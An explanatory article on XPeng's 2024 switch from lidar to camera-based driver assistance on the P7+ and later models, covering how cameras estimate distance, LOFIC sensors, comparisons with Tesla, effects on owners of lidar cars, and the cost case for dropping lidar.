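# XPeng's 2024 switch from lidar to camera-based driver assistance

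## What did XPeng change in 2024?

XPeng is a Chinese maker of electric cars. Its most capable driver-assistance software steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets while the driver watches. Until 2024 this software worked only on cars with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. In November 2024 XPeng launched the P7+, a large electric sedan that does the same job with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The company calls this sensing system AI Eagle Eye ("AI Hawkeye Visual Solution" in its English releases). XPeng then dropped lidar from the rest of its range, and as of December 2026 has not brought it back.

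Before 2024, XPeng sold many cars without lidar, but those cars did not offer the full city-driving function. In 2024 the company began offering that function on cars without lidar.

### What the sensors measure, and what the driver must do

A camera records the brightness and colour of light, so software can use its images to distinguish a red traffic light from a green one or read a road sign. A single image doesn't measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A pulse that bounces off a lorry 150 metres ahead returns after one microsecond. Many pulses sent in different directions build up a three-dimensional map of points around the car.

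Millimetre-wave radar works similarly but uses radio waves. It measures distance, as well as speed from the change in the echo's frequency, but at lower resolution than lidar. Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound pulse. They work over a few metres and help mainly with parking. Most carmakers combine several of these sensors into one picture of the road, which is called sensor fusion.

The industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake by itself, but the driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its set conditions. XNGP, XPeng's assistance system for city streets and highways, is Level 2 because it requires constant supervision.

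XPeng's language can blur whether the driver is still responsible. In August 2024, XPENG (2024) promised an "L3+" experience on Level 2 hardware within 18 months. The word "experience" is important because a Level 2 car may drive very smoothly and still leave the driver responsible at every moment.

### Lidar arrives, and starts to go

In April 2021, XPeng (2021) announced the P5 sedan, which it called the world's first production "smart EV" with automotive-grade lidar. The car was meant to extend Navigation Guided Pilot (NGP), which follows a navigation route under the driver's supervision, from highways to cities. In another release that September, XPeng (2021) scheduled the launch for September 15 and the first deliveries for October.

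Only the more expensive P5s had the new lidar sensor. Ren reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the premium edition, with lidar from Livox, an affiliate of the drone maker DJI, cost 223,900 yuan. The basic edition, without lidar, cost 157,900 yuan.

XPeng kept this split in later models, selling the G9 and G6 SUVs, the P7i sedan and the X9 people carrier in Pro and Max versions. According to CarNewsChina's *Xpeng launches upgrade chip scheme for owners of older spec cars* (2024), Pro cars had navigation-guided driving only on highways, while Max cars relied on lidar to provide it in cities too.

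XPeng made its first, modest moves away from lidar in 2023, when it sold the G9 in the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway without the two lidar units used in the Chinese version. According to Li's *Some models of Xiaopeng G9 will abandon the use of LiDAR*, XPeng's European head of product planning attributed the decision to cost. The European G9 kept 29 other sensors and offered adaptive cruise control, lane centring and lane changes.

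The P5 followed in September. *New XPeng P5 trims down options, bids farewell to LiDAR* (McDee, 2023) describes a relaunched car with two versions instead of five, no lidar option, and NGP for highways on the better version. In both cases XPeng removed the lidar and sold the car with simpler assistance, so neither car showed that the company could offer city driving assistance without lidar.

### AI Eagle Eye and the P7+

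Several events in 2024 suggested that XPeng was moving away from lidar. In February, photographs of an XPeng test car without lidar appeared on Chinese social media. In May, the company introduced an operating system with a large vision network that, according to chief executive He Xiaopeng, matched what lidar could do. He then went to the United States to try Tesla's camera-based system.

By July, Electrek's *XPeng's latest new model will reportedly dump LiDAR* had relayed a report from the news site CnEVPost that an upcoming model code-named F57, which became the P7+, would have cameras but no lidar.

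XPeng confirmed the plan at its tenth-anniversary gala in late August. It said the system, called AI Eagle Eye, would debut on the P7+ in the fourth quarter and later reach other models, including the cheaper MONA series.

XPeng also launched the M03, the first MONA car, at the gala. It went on sale that month, without lidar, at 119,800 to 155,800 yuan. It was not the first car with AI Eagle Eye, and the versions delivered in 2024 did not have the full XNGP system. XPeng reserved city driving assistance for the M03 Max, which it planned to deliver after the Chinese New Year of 2025. EVMagz reported that XPeng then moved deliveries to May.

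XPeng was still launching lidar cars a month after the gala, when it added a Max version of the X9 with two lidar units. *XPeng launches a new variant of its X9 MPV* (Electrek, 2024) and *XPeng adds new LiDAR-equipped Max variant of X9 MPV* (McDee, 2024) both treated the lidar as the car's main attraction.

The P7+ debuted in October. TechNode reported that it had 26 sensors, two Nvidia Orin chips and no lidar. Later that month XPeng's head of autonomous driving, Li Liyun, said that driver assistance would come as standard, with no subscription and no division into Pro and Max, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG P7+ model comes standard with Tianji XOS 5.4 system* (2024). XPeng had previously reserved city driving for its more expensive versions, so this was as big a commercial change as dropping lidar. Sales of the P7+ began on 7 November.

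刘 (2025), in *Inside XPENG P7+*, itemised the hardware:

- 11 cameras
- 3 millimetre-wave radars
- 12 ultrasonic sensors
- 2 Nvidia Orin-X chips, which together perform 508 trillion operations per second

The sensors total 26, matching TechNode's count. Two of the cameras, one facing forward and one back, have eight megapixels and use LOFIC, a pixel design that captures detail in very bright and very dark areas in one exposure. The sensor data goes to an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to turn it into driving decisions.

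The industry usually calls such a car "vision-only", but "lidar-free" describes the P7+ better because 15 of its 26 sensors are not cameras. In its launch release, XPENG (2024) listed the millimetre-wave and ultrasonic units as parts of AI Eagle Eye itself, not of a separate parking or braking system.

### From one model to the whole range

XPeng told investors in November 2024 that the P7+ was the start of a general policy. All new Max versions and facelifts from then on would use neither lidar nor high-definition maps, according to Dolphin Research's notes of the third-quarter earnings call.

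Government filings soon confirmed this. In December, *Xpeng "copies" Tesla and says goodbye to LiDAR on EVs* (Carmone, 2024) reported that the industry ministry's catalogue entries for the revised G6 and G9 did not mention lidar. *2025 Xpeng G6 revealed, Lidar dropped for Tesla-style camera-only ADAS* (Foong, 2024) noted that the G6 photographs also showed no lidar units, which sat near the headlights on the earlier Max cars.

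The updated G6 and G9 went on sale in March 2025, each with two fewer lidar units. The G9 kept its two Orin-X chips and combined them with LOFIC cameras, millimetre-wave radar and ultrasonic sensors, according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Updates G6 and G9 for 2025 And Trims Prices*. The P5, XPeng's first car with lidar, disappeared from the company's website at about the same time. The policy announced in November 2024 also covered the 2025 X9.

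Rumours that XPeng would return to lidar spread in the summer of 2025. Li Liyun called them "nonsense" in a message that XPeng vice-president Yu Tao posted on Weibo that August, and warned that people who spread them would hear from the legal department and the authorities. Burnett described XPeng in *Xpeng sticks with cameras, rejects LiDAR return reports* as the only major carmaker besides Tesla to attempt the camera-only approach.

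XPeng then extended the policy to driverless cars. On its November 2025 earnings call, it announced three robotaxis without lidar for 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *XPeng conference call* (2025).

In May 2026, XPeng launched the GX, a full-size SUV that is also the prototype for its robotaxi. When reporters at the launch asked He Xiaopeng about the spread of lidar among Chinese cars priced above 150,000 yuan, he said that lidar was no longer a necessity in cars, though it was still valuable in other industries, as Aya reported in *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*. XPeng had presented lidar in 2021 as part of what would let a supervised car handle city streets, but by 2026 it proposed to do without both lidar and supervision.

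By December 2026, no car in XPeng's range had lidar, and the versions differed in computing power. Internet Info Agency (2026) listed one of XPeng's own Turing chips in the Max, two in the Ultra SE and three in the Ultra. XPeng says the Ultra SE has Level 4 "potential", but this refers to its hardware, and drivers still have to watch the road.

### What happened to owners of the lidar cars

Owners of the older cars had some reason to worry in 2024 because of P5 buyers' earlier bad experience. In October 2023, XPeng announced that XNGP would go nationwide on the G6, G9 and P7i, but did not mention the P5.

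More than 700 P5 owners signed an open letter because the assisted city driving they had paid for still did not work in most Chinese cities (TechNode, *Xpeng Motors offers coupons following customer complaints about unfulfilled assisted driving features*, 2023). XPeng explained that the P5's older software depended heavily on high-definition maps, for which carmakers reportedly needed official approval. It offered owners of the premium version who had subscribed to the software a 20,000-yuan coupon towards another XPeng. It also promised P5 owners smaller updates, including steering assistance and more music apps.

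At the August 2024 gala, XPeng tried to reassure customers. The company said in its release that it had made its software compatible with both AI Eagle Eye and the lidar-equipped Max versions, to ensure "consistency in advanced smart driving experiences" between them. XPeng also planned to extend XOS 5.4, the software that came out with the P7+, to its other models.

In November, XPeng also offered owners of Pro cars an upgrade for 19,999 yuan, provided that at least 1,000 people signed up. It would add a second Orin-X chip and unlock city driving using cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Max owners could draw the awkward conclusion that a second chip and new software would now do what had until recently required two lidars.

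In March 2026, XPeng began to release its second-generation VLA, a vision-language-action model that replaced the 2024 software, to cars with two or three Turing chips. Every car with Orin-X chips had to wait, including the P7+, which was little more than a year old. European owners also had to wait. XPeng offered them an update called XOS 5.8.7 that month and planned the global release of the new model for 2027 (XPENG, 2026).

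XPeng prepared a "distilled" version for the Orin-X cars, a smaller network trained to reproduce the behaviour of the large one. In August 2026, He Xiaopeng said that it would arrive in the fourth quarter, according to *又跳票？何小鹏：第四季度发布第二代VLA双Orin* (何, 2026), whose headline begins "Delayed again?"

Cars with a single Turing chip got their distilled version first, in the general rollout of 22 September (Aya, 2026, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup*). XPeng later reported good results from it, including 28% fewer takeovers per hundred kilometres on small roads, according to 凤凰网's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026). These are the company's own percentages, given without the underlying counts.

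The release schedule for the distilled Lite version of XPeng's second-generation VLA on cars with two Orin-X chips came out on 25 November 2026. According to IT之家's *小鹏第二代VLA Lite蒸馏版12月开启双Orin-X车型首批推送* (2026), the first batch in December includes the 2024 P7+, the M03 Max and the 2025 versions of the G6, G7, G9 and X9. All of these belong to the lidar-free generation. The remaining dual Orin-X cars are scheduled to follow in the first quarter of 2027.

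XPeng did not name the older lidar-equipped Max cars, but they have the same pair of chips, so they are presumably in the second batch. If so, XPeng would keep its 2024 promise of consistency only in a weak sense, because these cars would eventually get the same software but would be the last to get it. The P5, which came before the Orin-X cars, is not on the schedule.

It is unclear what the lidar in those cars will do after the update. In *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, Sia (2026) explained how XPeng fitted the model onto the older chip, on which a conventional model of this type takes several seconds to process a scene. XPeng claims a speed-up of as much as 40 times, partly from a component that processes images from seven cameras, picking out traffic lights, pedestrians and lane markings and spending less computation on the sky. Sia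 mentions no lidar input, so the new software may not use the two lidar units that some owners paid extra for.

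## How does AI Eagle Eye judge distance without lidar, and how does it compare with Tesla's system?

The P7+ uses a neural network to estimate most distances from camera images, because its radars are too coarse and its ultrasonic sensors too short-ranged to measure those distances on their own. For example, the network estimates how far away a stalled car or a fallen branch is.

### Timing a pulse and measuring a picture

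Lidar pulses last from a few nanoseconds to a few microseconds, according to Vaughan and Cherian in *汽车激光雷达简介*, a Texas Instruments introduction to the sensor. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, so an echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. A one-nanosecond timing error changes the result by 15 centimetres, whether the object is 15 or 150 metres away. Lidar has a limited range too, because distant echoes are fainter and the points land further apart. But the calculation works for anything that reflects the pulse, even if the software can't recognise it.

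A camera gives the software the sizes and positions of objects in an image, and the simplest clue to distance is that objects look smaller when they are farther away. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) gives the relation as Z = fH/h, where Z is the distance, H is the object's true height, h is its height in the image in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels.

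If a camera has a 30-degree field of view and an image 3,840 pixels wide, a common width for eight megapixels, f is about 7,170 pixels. A car 1.5 metres high and 150 metres ahead is then about 72 pixels tall in the image, and a one-pixel error in that height changes the distance estimate by about 2 metres. With a 120-degree field of view and the same image width, f drops to about 1,110 pixels, the car is only about 11 pixels tall, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by roughly 13 metres.

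Both fields of view are assumptions, not XPeng's specifications, but they show why carmakers fit more than one forward camera. According to TechInsights' *Summary* (2025) of a teardown, the older XPeng P7 had wide-angle and telephoto front cameras, with telephoto used to detect things up to 200 metres ahead.

The error also grows with the square of the distance. With the narrow lens, a one-pixel mistake produces an error of about 23 centimetres at 50 metres, and nine times that at 150 metres. A sharper camera reduces this error but doesn't correct a wrong value for H, the car's height. If the software mistakes a 1.65-metre-tall SUV for a 1.5-metre-tall saloon, it will place the SUV at 136 metres instead of 150.

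### What trained networks use

Engineers train a modern network on many images, from which it learns the cues that predict distance well, rather than programming Z = fH/h into it. Van Dijk and de Croon list several of these cues, including texture, converging lines, shading and the way near objects hide far ones. They also give a second formula, Z = fY/y, where Y is the camera's height above the road and y is how far below the image centre an object touches the ground. This formula doesn't need the object's size, but it assumes a flat road and a known camera tilt.

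To find out whether size or position mattered more, researchers cut cars out of street photographs, pasted them back at different sizes and positions, and ran the images through MonoDepth, a well-known network for judging depth from one picture. Its estimates were good when both size and position changed, as they would on a real road. It still did fairly well when only the position changed, but its estimate didn't change when only the size did.

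A network that judges distance from an object's position in the image is sensitive to tilt. Suppose the narrow camera described above sits 1.4 metres off the ground. If braking dips the car's nose by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, a car 150 metres away appears to be about 185 metres away. MonoDepth corrected for such changes only partly, by roughly 60% to 70%. It also failed to detect some objects absent from its training images, and a pasted-in fridge and a dog appeared as flat road in its depth estimates.

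That was one network in 2019, and production systems have advanced a lot since then. How they judge depth is less clear. *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) found no earlier study that clearly linked the depth cues people use to the performance of modern networks.

A car can also use its own movement to judge distance. Suppose it approaches a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, covering 30 metres in one second. If the vehicle's height in the narrow camera's image grows from 72 pixels to 90 in that time, the vehicle must now be 120 metres away. The software doesn't need to know the vehicle's true height, but it does need time, because the image grows by less than two pixels in the first tenth of a second. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes a car that comes over a hill and finds another one stopped on the far side. Lidar can measure the distance to the stopped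 car as soon as it comes into view, while a camera system may need several frames.

Two cameras with overlapping views can judge distance without that wait, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. The shift is small at long range, though. With two of the narrow cameras 20 centimetres apart, a car at 150 metres shifts by just under ten pixels, so a one-pixel error puts the distance estimate off by about 16 metres.

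A network combines all these clues, and the errors partly cancel out, so none of the figures above is a prediction for the P7+. Tests of research models suggest that distance is hardest to judge at long range. In *TruckDrive* (2026), a study of highway driving, every type of model got worse with distance, including those using lidar. Camera-only models did worst, with scores for locating objects in three dimensions up to 99% lower. On railways, *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) reported an average depth error of 12.85 metres from a single camera, with much larger errors at long range.

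Judging distance is easier at city speeds. 刘 drove a P7+ through central Shanghai in April 2025 and found that the car judged the distance of other vehicles well and felt nearly the same as XPeng's lidar cars. It hesitated in narrow streets with badly parked cars and people crossing at random. These are one reviewer's impressions from a single drive, without measurements.

### How LOFIC helps the camera

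A network can judge an object's distance only if the object shows up in the image, and XPeng's LOFIC cameras help with this. Light frees electrons in a pixel, and the sensor counts them to measure brightness. Once an ordinary pixel is full of electrons, extra light makes no difference, so a white lorry and the bright sky behind it come out the same white.

Takayanagi, Miyauchi and colleagues (2019), who built a prototype LOFIC sensor, describe how its pixels get round this:

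1. The light-sensitive part of the pixel, the photodiode, fills with electrons as usual.
2. When it is full, the surplus flows into a capacitor inside the same pixel.
3. After the exposure, the sensor reads the charge in the photodiode with high amplification and little noise. This reading suits dark areas.
4. It then adds the overflow to the photodiode's charge and reads the total with low amplification. This reading suits bright areas.
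5. The two readings combine into one image.

In their prototype, the first reading could register about 7,000 electrons and the second about 120,000. Engineers express the benefit as dynamic range in decibels, calculated as 20 log₁₀(capacity/noise). If the noise level is assumed to be two electrons, the smaller capacity gives about 71 decibels and the larger about 96. Takayanagi and colleagues say that ordinary sensors reach 70 decibels or less, and that a night scene with both a face and a traffic sign needs more than 85.

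XPeng gave the example of a tunnel exit, where it said LOFIC would keep the vehicle in front from vanishing into the glare, TechNode reported. Suppose a dim object inside the tunnel produces 10 electrons in a pixel and the sunlit car beyond the exit produces 100,000. The ordinary pixel fills up at 7,000, so the car disappears, while the LOFIC pixel records both objects. An exposure 15 times shorter would bring the car back in the ordinary pixel, but the dim object would then produce less than one electron and be lost in the noise.

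Cameras can also cover a wide range of brightness by combining a long exposure with a short one, but this can make a lit LED traffic light look dark. LEDs flicker too fast for people to see, and the short exposure can fall between two flashes. OMNIVISION's *A New Era for Single-Exposure HDR* (2023) presents LOFIC as a remedy. The sensor maker planned to mass-produce an eight-megapixel LOFIC chip for cars in the second half of 2024, when the P7+ appeared, but its paper doesn't name XPeng as a customer.

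XPENG's claim that its version was the "world's first LOFIC architecture" can't be right as it stands. Takayanagi and colleagues cite a LOFIC sensor from 2005, and TechNode mentions an Honor phone that had one months before the P7+. Pandaily's *The XPeng P7+ Debuts, Positioned As the World's First AI Car* (2024) words the claim more narrowly, as the industry's first "single pixel" LOFIC. This probably means each pixel has one photodiode, rather than a large one paired with a small one. Sony has built a car sensor with paired photodiodes, and Yamanaka, Jiang and colleagues report that it has a dynamic range of 105 decibels in a single exposure.

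LOFIC raises the amount of light a pixel can record before it fills up. It doesn't add light to a dark scene, so a pedestrian in black on an unlit road is about as hard to see as before. It also can't correct for a dirty lens or restore contrast lost to fog. Fog weakens lidar too, as Miller points out, but hardly affects radar, which is one good reason for XPeng to have kept radar on the P7+. LOFIC doesn't add pixels either, so the car at 150 metres is still 72 pixels tall.

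### From pictures to a steering command

MonoDepth's trouble with the fridge points to a weakness in any system that must recognise an object before it can locate it. Occupancy networks address this by dividing the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicting from the camera images which cubes are full and what fills them, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving*. The car can then register that an overturned trailer fills a space without having to match the trailer to a category.

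Tesla showed the best-known occupancy network in 2022. According to *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the network extracts features from each camera's image. For each position in space, or voxel, it combines the matching features from all the cameras and predicts whether that position is occupied, by what, and how it is moving. This takes about 10 milliseconds on the car's computer. XPeng's May 2024 software, covered in Electrek's *XPeng rolls out AI-powered OS with 2K pure vision ADAS*, also included an occupancy network. Voxels give a camera-based car something like lidar's map of points, but the distances are still estimates.

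When XPeng announced AI Eagle Eye that August, it said the system could process visual information "without conversion", feeding it directly into the neural network. The company didn't explain the phrase in its release, but it probably means that XPeng removed the hand-off between two programs found in older systems. The first converts the images into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and the second plans a route around them. The second program can't use anything missing from the list, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. In an end-to-end model, the planning part works from the network's internal representation of the images, and engineers train all the parts together.

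The drawback is that errors become harder to trace. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers can't easily tell whether the network got a distance wrong or got it right and braked anyway. Miller makes this objection to Tesla's system, and it applies equally to XPeng's.

Pandaily reported that XPeng planned to release a new iteration of the 2024 model every two days and, at a later stage, to use a cloud-based model that would grow fivefold with each version. In 2026 the company replaced the 2024 model with its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA model builds on a network that can discuss images in words, and it usually produces something like a verbal description before it produces an action. According to ifeng's admiring article *小鹏特斯拉同台竞技，中国智驾达到全球新高度* (2026), XPeng's second generation drops this "language translation" step and goes straight from images to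 driving commands.

The model in the research paper *X-Foresight* (2026) takes in images from several cameras, language instructions and the state of the car. It predicts the car's next actions, an overhead map of the surroundings, and each camera's next view. A second network turns the predicted views into images and feeds them back into the model, which lets it predict several steps ahead. The overhead map includes distance, which the model predicts along with its other outputs.

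*X-Mind* (2026) uses a similar predictive model to plan the car's path, and proposes training later versions on raw, unlabelled driving logs. XPeng said it had trained X-Mind on hundreds of millions of frames of real driving, according to AutoTechInsight's *Xpeng unveils X-Mind predictive world model for autonomous driving*.

Some of this has reached customers' cars. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0* (2026) reported that the September 2026 update included a memory of the last 30 seconds of road and X-Foresight, which predicts other road users' movements up to six seconds ahead. The model in the car had 3.5 times as many parameters as before. Memory matters for judging distance because comparing frames over time is one of the few ways a camera system can tell how far away an unrecognised object is. The distilled version for older cars also uses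 earlier frames, according to Sia.

### XPeng's perception figures

In 2024, XPeng claimed a 125% longer perception distance and 40% faster recognition for AI Eagle Eye, according to EVMagz's *Xpeng P7+ Electric Liftback Unveiled in China* (2024). Neither that report nor XPeng's August release gives a baseline or a test method, so nobody can check or interpret the figures.

The plausibility of the 125% increase depends on the baseline, which is missing. The increase makes the new distance 2.25 times the old one, which is quite plausible if XPeng was comparing the new cameras with its own older ones. With the same field of view, doubling the number of pixels across the image lets a car appear at the same pixel height from twice as far away, and better contrast could account for the rest of the increase. The claim would be far more surprising if the comparison was with lidar.

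In October 2024, He Xiaopeng said that AI Eagle Eye had proved more accurate in collecting information, which Ren, in *Xpeng bets on Eagle Eye technology to enhance autonomous driving*, took as a comparison with the lidar on XPeng's existing cars. The claim is true for colours, road signs and brake lights, which lidar can't read, but it would need measurements to support it for distance.

### How Tesla's system differs

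The trade press describes both companies' systems as "pure vision". The hardware is less alike than that suggests.

| | XPeng | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 11 on the P7+ | 8 outside the car |
| Millimetre-wave radar | 3 on the P7+ | Removed in 2021–22; later role disputed |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 12 on the P7+ | None on new cars; Tesla began removing them in 2022 |
| Training data | Short clips from customers' cars | Video from customers' cars |
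| City driving in China | Supervised | Supervised |

Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought radar back in late 2023, as part of its Hardware 4 computer and sensor set, and fed the radar data into its neural network. But the same article describes Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi as having no radar, and Gasgoo's *Is LiDAR No Longer Necessary in the Automotive Sector?* still classed Tesla's system as pure vision in 2026. It is unclear which Tesla models use radar, but XPeng openly counts radar as part of its system, while Tesla presents its own as camera-only.

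Tesla's forward cameras have different focal lengths, for near, medium and long range, and its network uses both overlapping views and motion between frames to judge distance. Tesla estimates that its cars can see other vehicles about 250 metres ahead on highways, according to Miller. Detecting a car at that range is easier than measuring its distance accurately. With the narrow camera from the earlier example, a one-pixel error at 250 metres would put the distance estimate off by nearly 6 metres.

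XPeng's P7+ can perform 508 trillion operations per second, and a later P7 with three of XPeng's own Turing chips can perform 2,250 trillion, according to AutoUA. Tesla rated its 2019 computer at 144 trillion, and its newer Hardware 4 is more powerful. Companies count operations differently, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what each car can run.

Both companies learn from their customers' driving. Candice Yuan, XPeng's head of autonomous-driving product, said in 2025 that the company trains mainly on clips of 10 to 30 seconds from customers' cars. She added that lidar data was of no use to the model, which Kothari (2025) questions in *Why Xpeng Is Taking Tesla's Controversial Approach To Autonomy*. Tesla started earlier and on a larger scale. Miller writes that by 2019 it had data from more than a billion miles of driving with its Autopilot system, and a routine for finding situations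 the software handled badly, collecting similar ones from the fleet and retraining on them.

In comments on Tesla's arrival reported by News18a, Liu Xianming, who runs XPeng's General Intelligence Center, cited the company's store of Chinese driving data as an advantage but acknowledged that Tesla was stronger in some technical areas.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, did not yet have approval in China in October 2024. A version came out there in 2025, and XPeng's president, Brian Gu, said that XPeng's system had done better on Chinese roads, according to Confino (2025) in *Fortune*. On 21 May 2026 Tesla announced that supervised FSD was available in the country. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road, as with XNGP.

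He Xiaopeng tried FSD before XPeng announced AI Eagle Eye. CnEVPost (2024) reported that he drove a Tesla with version 12.3.6 around San Francisco in June 2024 and asked on Weibo whether anyone could lend him one with the newer 12.4.1. He also rode in Waymo's driverless cars, which use lidar. He concluded that Waymo did better in downtown San Francisco, while FSD excelled in Silicon Valley and on highways. According to Teslarati, he said XPeng would learn from FSD but thought Chinese roads might be harder for FSD.

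On a later visit he tried version 14.2 and called it "near-Level 4", as Teslarati also reported. He then set XPeng a target of matching that version's performance in China by 30 August 2026, according to TeslaMagz.

XPeng matched or beat Tesla in two media drives around that deadline. Sina's *中美辅助驾驶北京晚高峰对决* (2026) reports that testers had to intervene twice with the second-generation VLA and ten times with FSD in a Beijing evening rush hour. In Amsterdam that September, ifeng judged the two about equal overall, though on one narrow street the XPeng passed a parked vehicle at the first attempt and the Tesla had to reverse twice. Single drives can't establish a reliable takeover rate, and judging distance from images is easiest on low-speed city streets. Neither drive tested whether either car can accurately locate a stopped vehicle 150 metres away.

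## Why did XPeng drop lidar, and have its reasons held up?

XPeng gave three reasons for dropping lidar: cars without it were cheaper to build, its AI model could not use lidar data, and cameras had more potential. The cost argument was good in 2024 but is much weaker now, because lidar prices have fallen. The data argument holds for XPeng's model but not for AI models in general. The argument that cameras had more potential depends mostly on test results that XPeng has not published in enough detail to check.

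### How much lidar added to the cost of a car

On the *XPEV Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), a week before XPeng announced AI Eagle Eye, He Xiaopeng told investors that the P7+ had beaten the company's cost targets for both driver-assistance hardware and the whole car. He expected the cheaper hardware to bring XNGP to cars priced at about $20,000, so that more people would use it and their driving would supply more data to improve it.

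Later in the call, Ming Hsun Lee of Bank of America asked where further savings would come from, given that XPeng planned to use less lidar and was buying parts jointly with Volkswagen. He Xiaopeng mentioned technology, supply-chain reform and the Volkswagen partnership, but gave no figure for lidar. When Lee then asked about the camera-based system, He said that doing without "sensors" (presumably lidar) and high-definition maps would reduce costs "significantly", but he didn't separate the two savings.

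TechNode reported that He had told investors in May 2024 that XPeng had cut the cost of making its cars by 25% with the P7+, through "technological advancements". Removing lidar can account for only a small part of that cut. The P7+ started at 186,800 yuan, or about 165,000 yuan before value-added tax. If XPeng made a 10% margin, in line with the "double-digits" its finance chief forecast on the August call, the car cost about 149,000 yuan to build. A comparable car would have cost about 198,000 yuan before the 25% cut, so the saving would be nearly 50,000 yuan. At $500 each, the two lidars on XPeng's earlier Max cars would account for about 14% of that saving, and at $200 each, about 6%. Much of the rest probably came from the new vehicle platform, cheaper purchasing and the iron-based battery.

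The price of a main lidar for Level 2 cars fell from $500 to about $200 in the two years to 2025, according to Gasgoo. *Lidar vs. Pure Vision* (China Automotive News, 2025) reports that Hu Jianyao, a researcher at an institute of China's industry ministry, expects it to drop below $80. The table shows how much two lidars would add to the cost of a car at each price, at an exchange rate of 7.17 yuan to the dollar.

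| Price of one lidar | Cost of two | Share of the P7+ starting price | Share of a $20,000 car's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (2023) | 7,170 yuan | 3.8% | 5% |
| $200 (2025) | 2,870 yuan | 1.5% | 2% |
| $80 (Hu's forecast) | 1,150 yuan | 0.6% | 0.8% |

A saving of 3.8% was a lot for XPeng in 2024, because its gross margin on vehicles was only 6.4% in the second quarter. Two lidars at the old price would have cost more than half as much as XPeng earned on a typical car before overheads. By the third quarter of 2026 the margin had risen to 13.1%, according to *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* (黄, 2026), and two lidars at $200 would take up little more than a tenth of it.

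Lidar shortages may also have influenced XPeng's decision, though the company didn't advertise this. On the August 2024 call, Tina Hou of Goldman Sachs said lidar had been the main supply bottleneck for the G6, and asked whether the lidar-free M03 would therefore reach full production faster. XPeng's finance chief didn't dispute this. He said the company had learned from the G6 and X9 launches and had planned ahead for shortages of key components.

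### Lidar became cheap enough for small cars

XPeng did bring city driving assistance to cars at around $20,000 with the M03 Max in 2025. But by then its rivals were putting lidar into similarly priced cars. In July 2025, Leapmotor launched lidar versions of its B01 sedan from 113,800 yuan, less than the launch price of the cheapest M03. Gasgoo reported that by 2026 lidar was available in cars priced at about 80,000 yuan, including the Leapmotor A10 and a version of the Changan Qiyuan Q05. A carmaker therefore no longer has to give up lidar to sell a cheap car, though the software in these cars may not be as capable as XPeng's.

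Chinese carmakers installed 2.756 million main lidars in 2025, according to Gasgoo, and 21% of new energy passenger cars (electric cars and plug-in hybrids) had one. In the first quarter of 2026 they installed more than 985,000 lidars, nearly as many as in the whole first half of 2025.

Hesai, the largest supplier, shipped 638,100 lidars for driver assistance in the third quarter of 2026, 67.6% more than a year earlier (刘, 2026, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*). The total was slightly below the company's expectations, and its finance chief blamed a weak car market. Hesai also announced that Wuling, which is known for inexpensive cars, had ordered lidars for its high-volume models (*内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026).

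Hesai's lidar revenue that quarter was 978 million yuan on 729,673 units, including those for robots. The average was about 1,340 yuan per unit, or $200 at the exchange rate Hesai used. It covers both cheap short-range units and main lidars, so it isn't the price of any particular sensor. But it suggests that $200 was a realistic figure for a large buyer, and that the steepest fall in prices was over.

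### Computing costs

Using lidar costs more than the price of the sensor. Lu Wenliang, a car-industry researcher quoted by China Automotive News, pointed out that lidar also needs processing chips, data links and controllers. XPeng may have saved some of these added costs, but the P7+ used the same two Orin-X chips as the lidar-equipped Max cars, so XPeng saved nothing on the main processors at first.

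Hu argued the opposite. A camera-based system has to make up for its simpler hardware with computing power and huge amounts of training data, and he warned that building supercomputing centres for this could cost more than the lidar. XPeng has set aside 30,000 AI chips for its driving research, according to *小鹏机器人IRON不使用激光雷达，采取纯视觉方案* (何 and 焦, 2026).

XPeng delivered 118,390 cars in the third quarter of 2026. Two lidars on each, at Hesai's average price, would have cost roughly 317 million yuan, a substantial sum for a company that lost 870 million yuan that quarter. XPeng spent 2.85 billion yuan on research and development in the same quarter (*小鹏营收交付双增 盈利仍待规模兑现*, 2026), compared with 1.47 billion in the second quarter of 2024. The lidar saving would therefore cover at most about 11% of the research budget, which also pays for new car models, chips and robots.

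Only the extra computing that XPeng needs because it has no lidar counts against the saving, and no published figure separates it from the rest of the company's AI spending. Li Auto and Huawei have also built large computing centres, even though they use lidar. The lidar saving also grows with every car sold, while training costs do not. XPeng expects to deliver at least 169,000 cars in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would spread the cost of training over many more cars.

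### Can an AI model use lidar data?

XPeng's Candice Yuan (Yuan Tingting) gave a more fundamental reason in September 2025. She told CarNewsChina, in remarks quoted by Kothari, that "the lidar data can't contribute to the AI system". Unlike the video XPeng used to train its VLA model, she said, lidar data "can't be absorbed".

This is wrong as a general statement. Engineers can sort lidar's points into the same overhead grid or small cubes that camera networks use, then train one network on both. Kothari notes that Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless taxis in the United States, train their AI on lidar data. The highway study *TruckDrive* also tested models that used lidar data.

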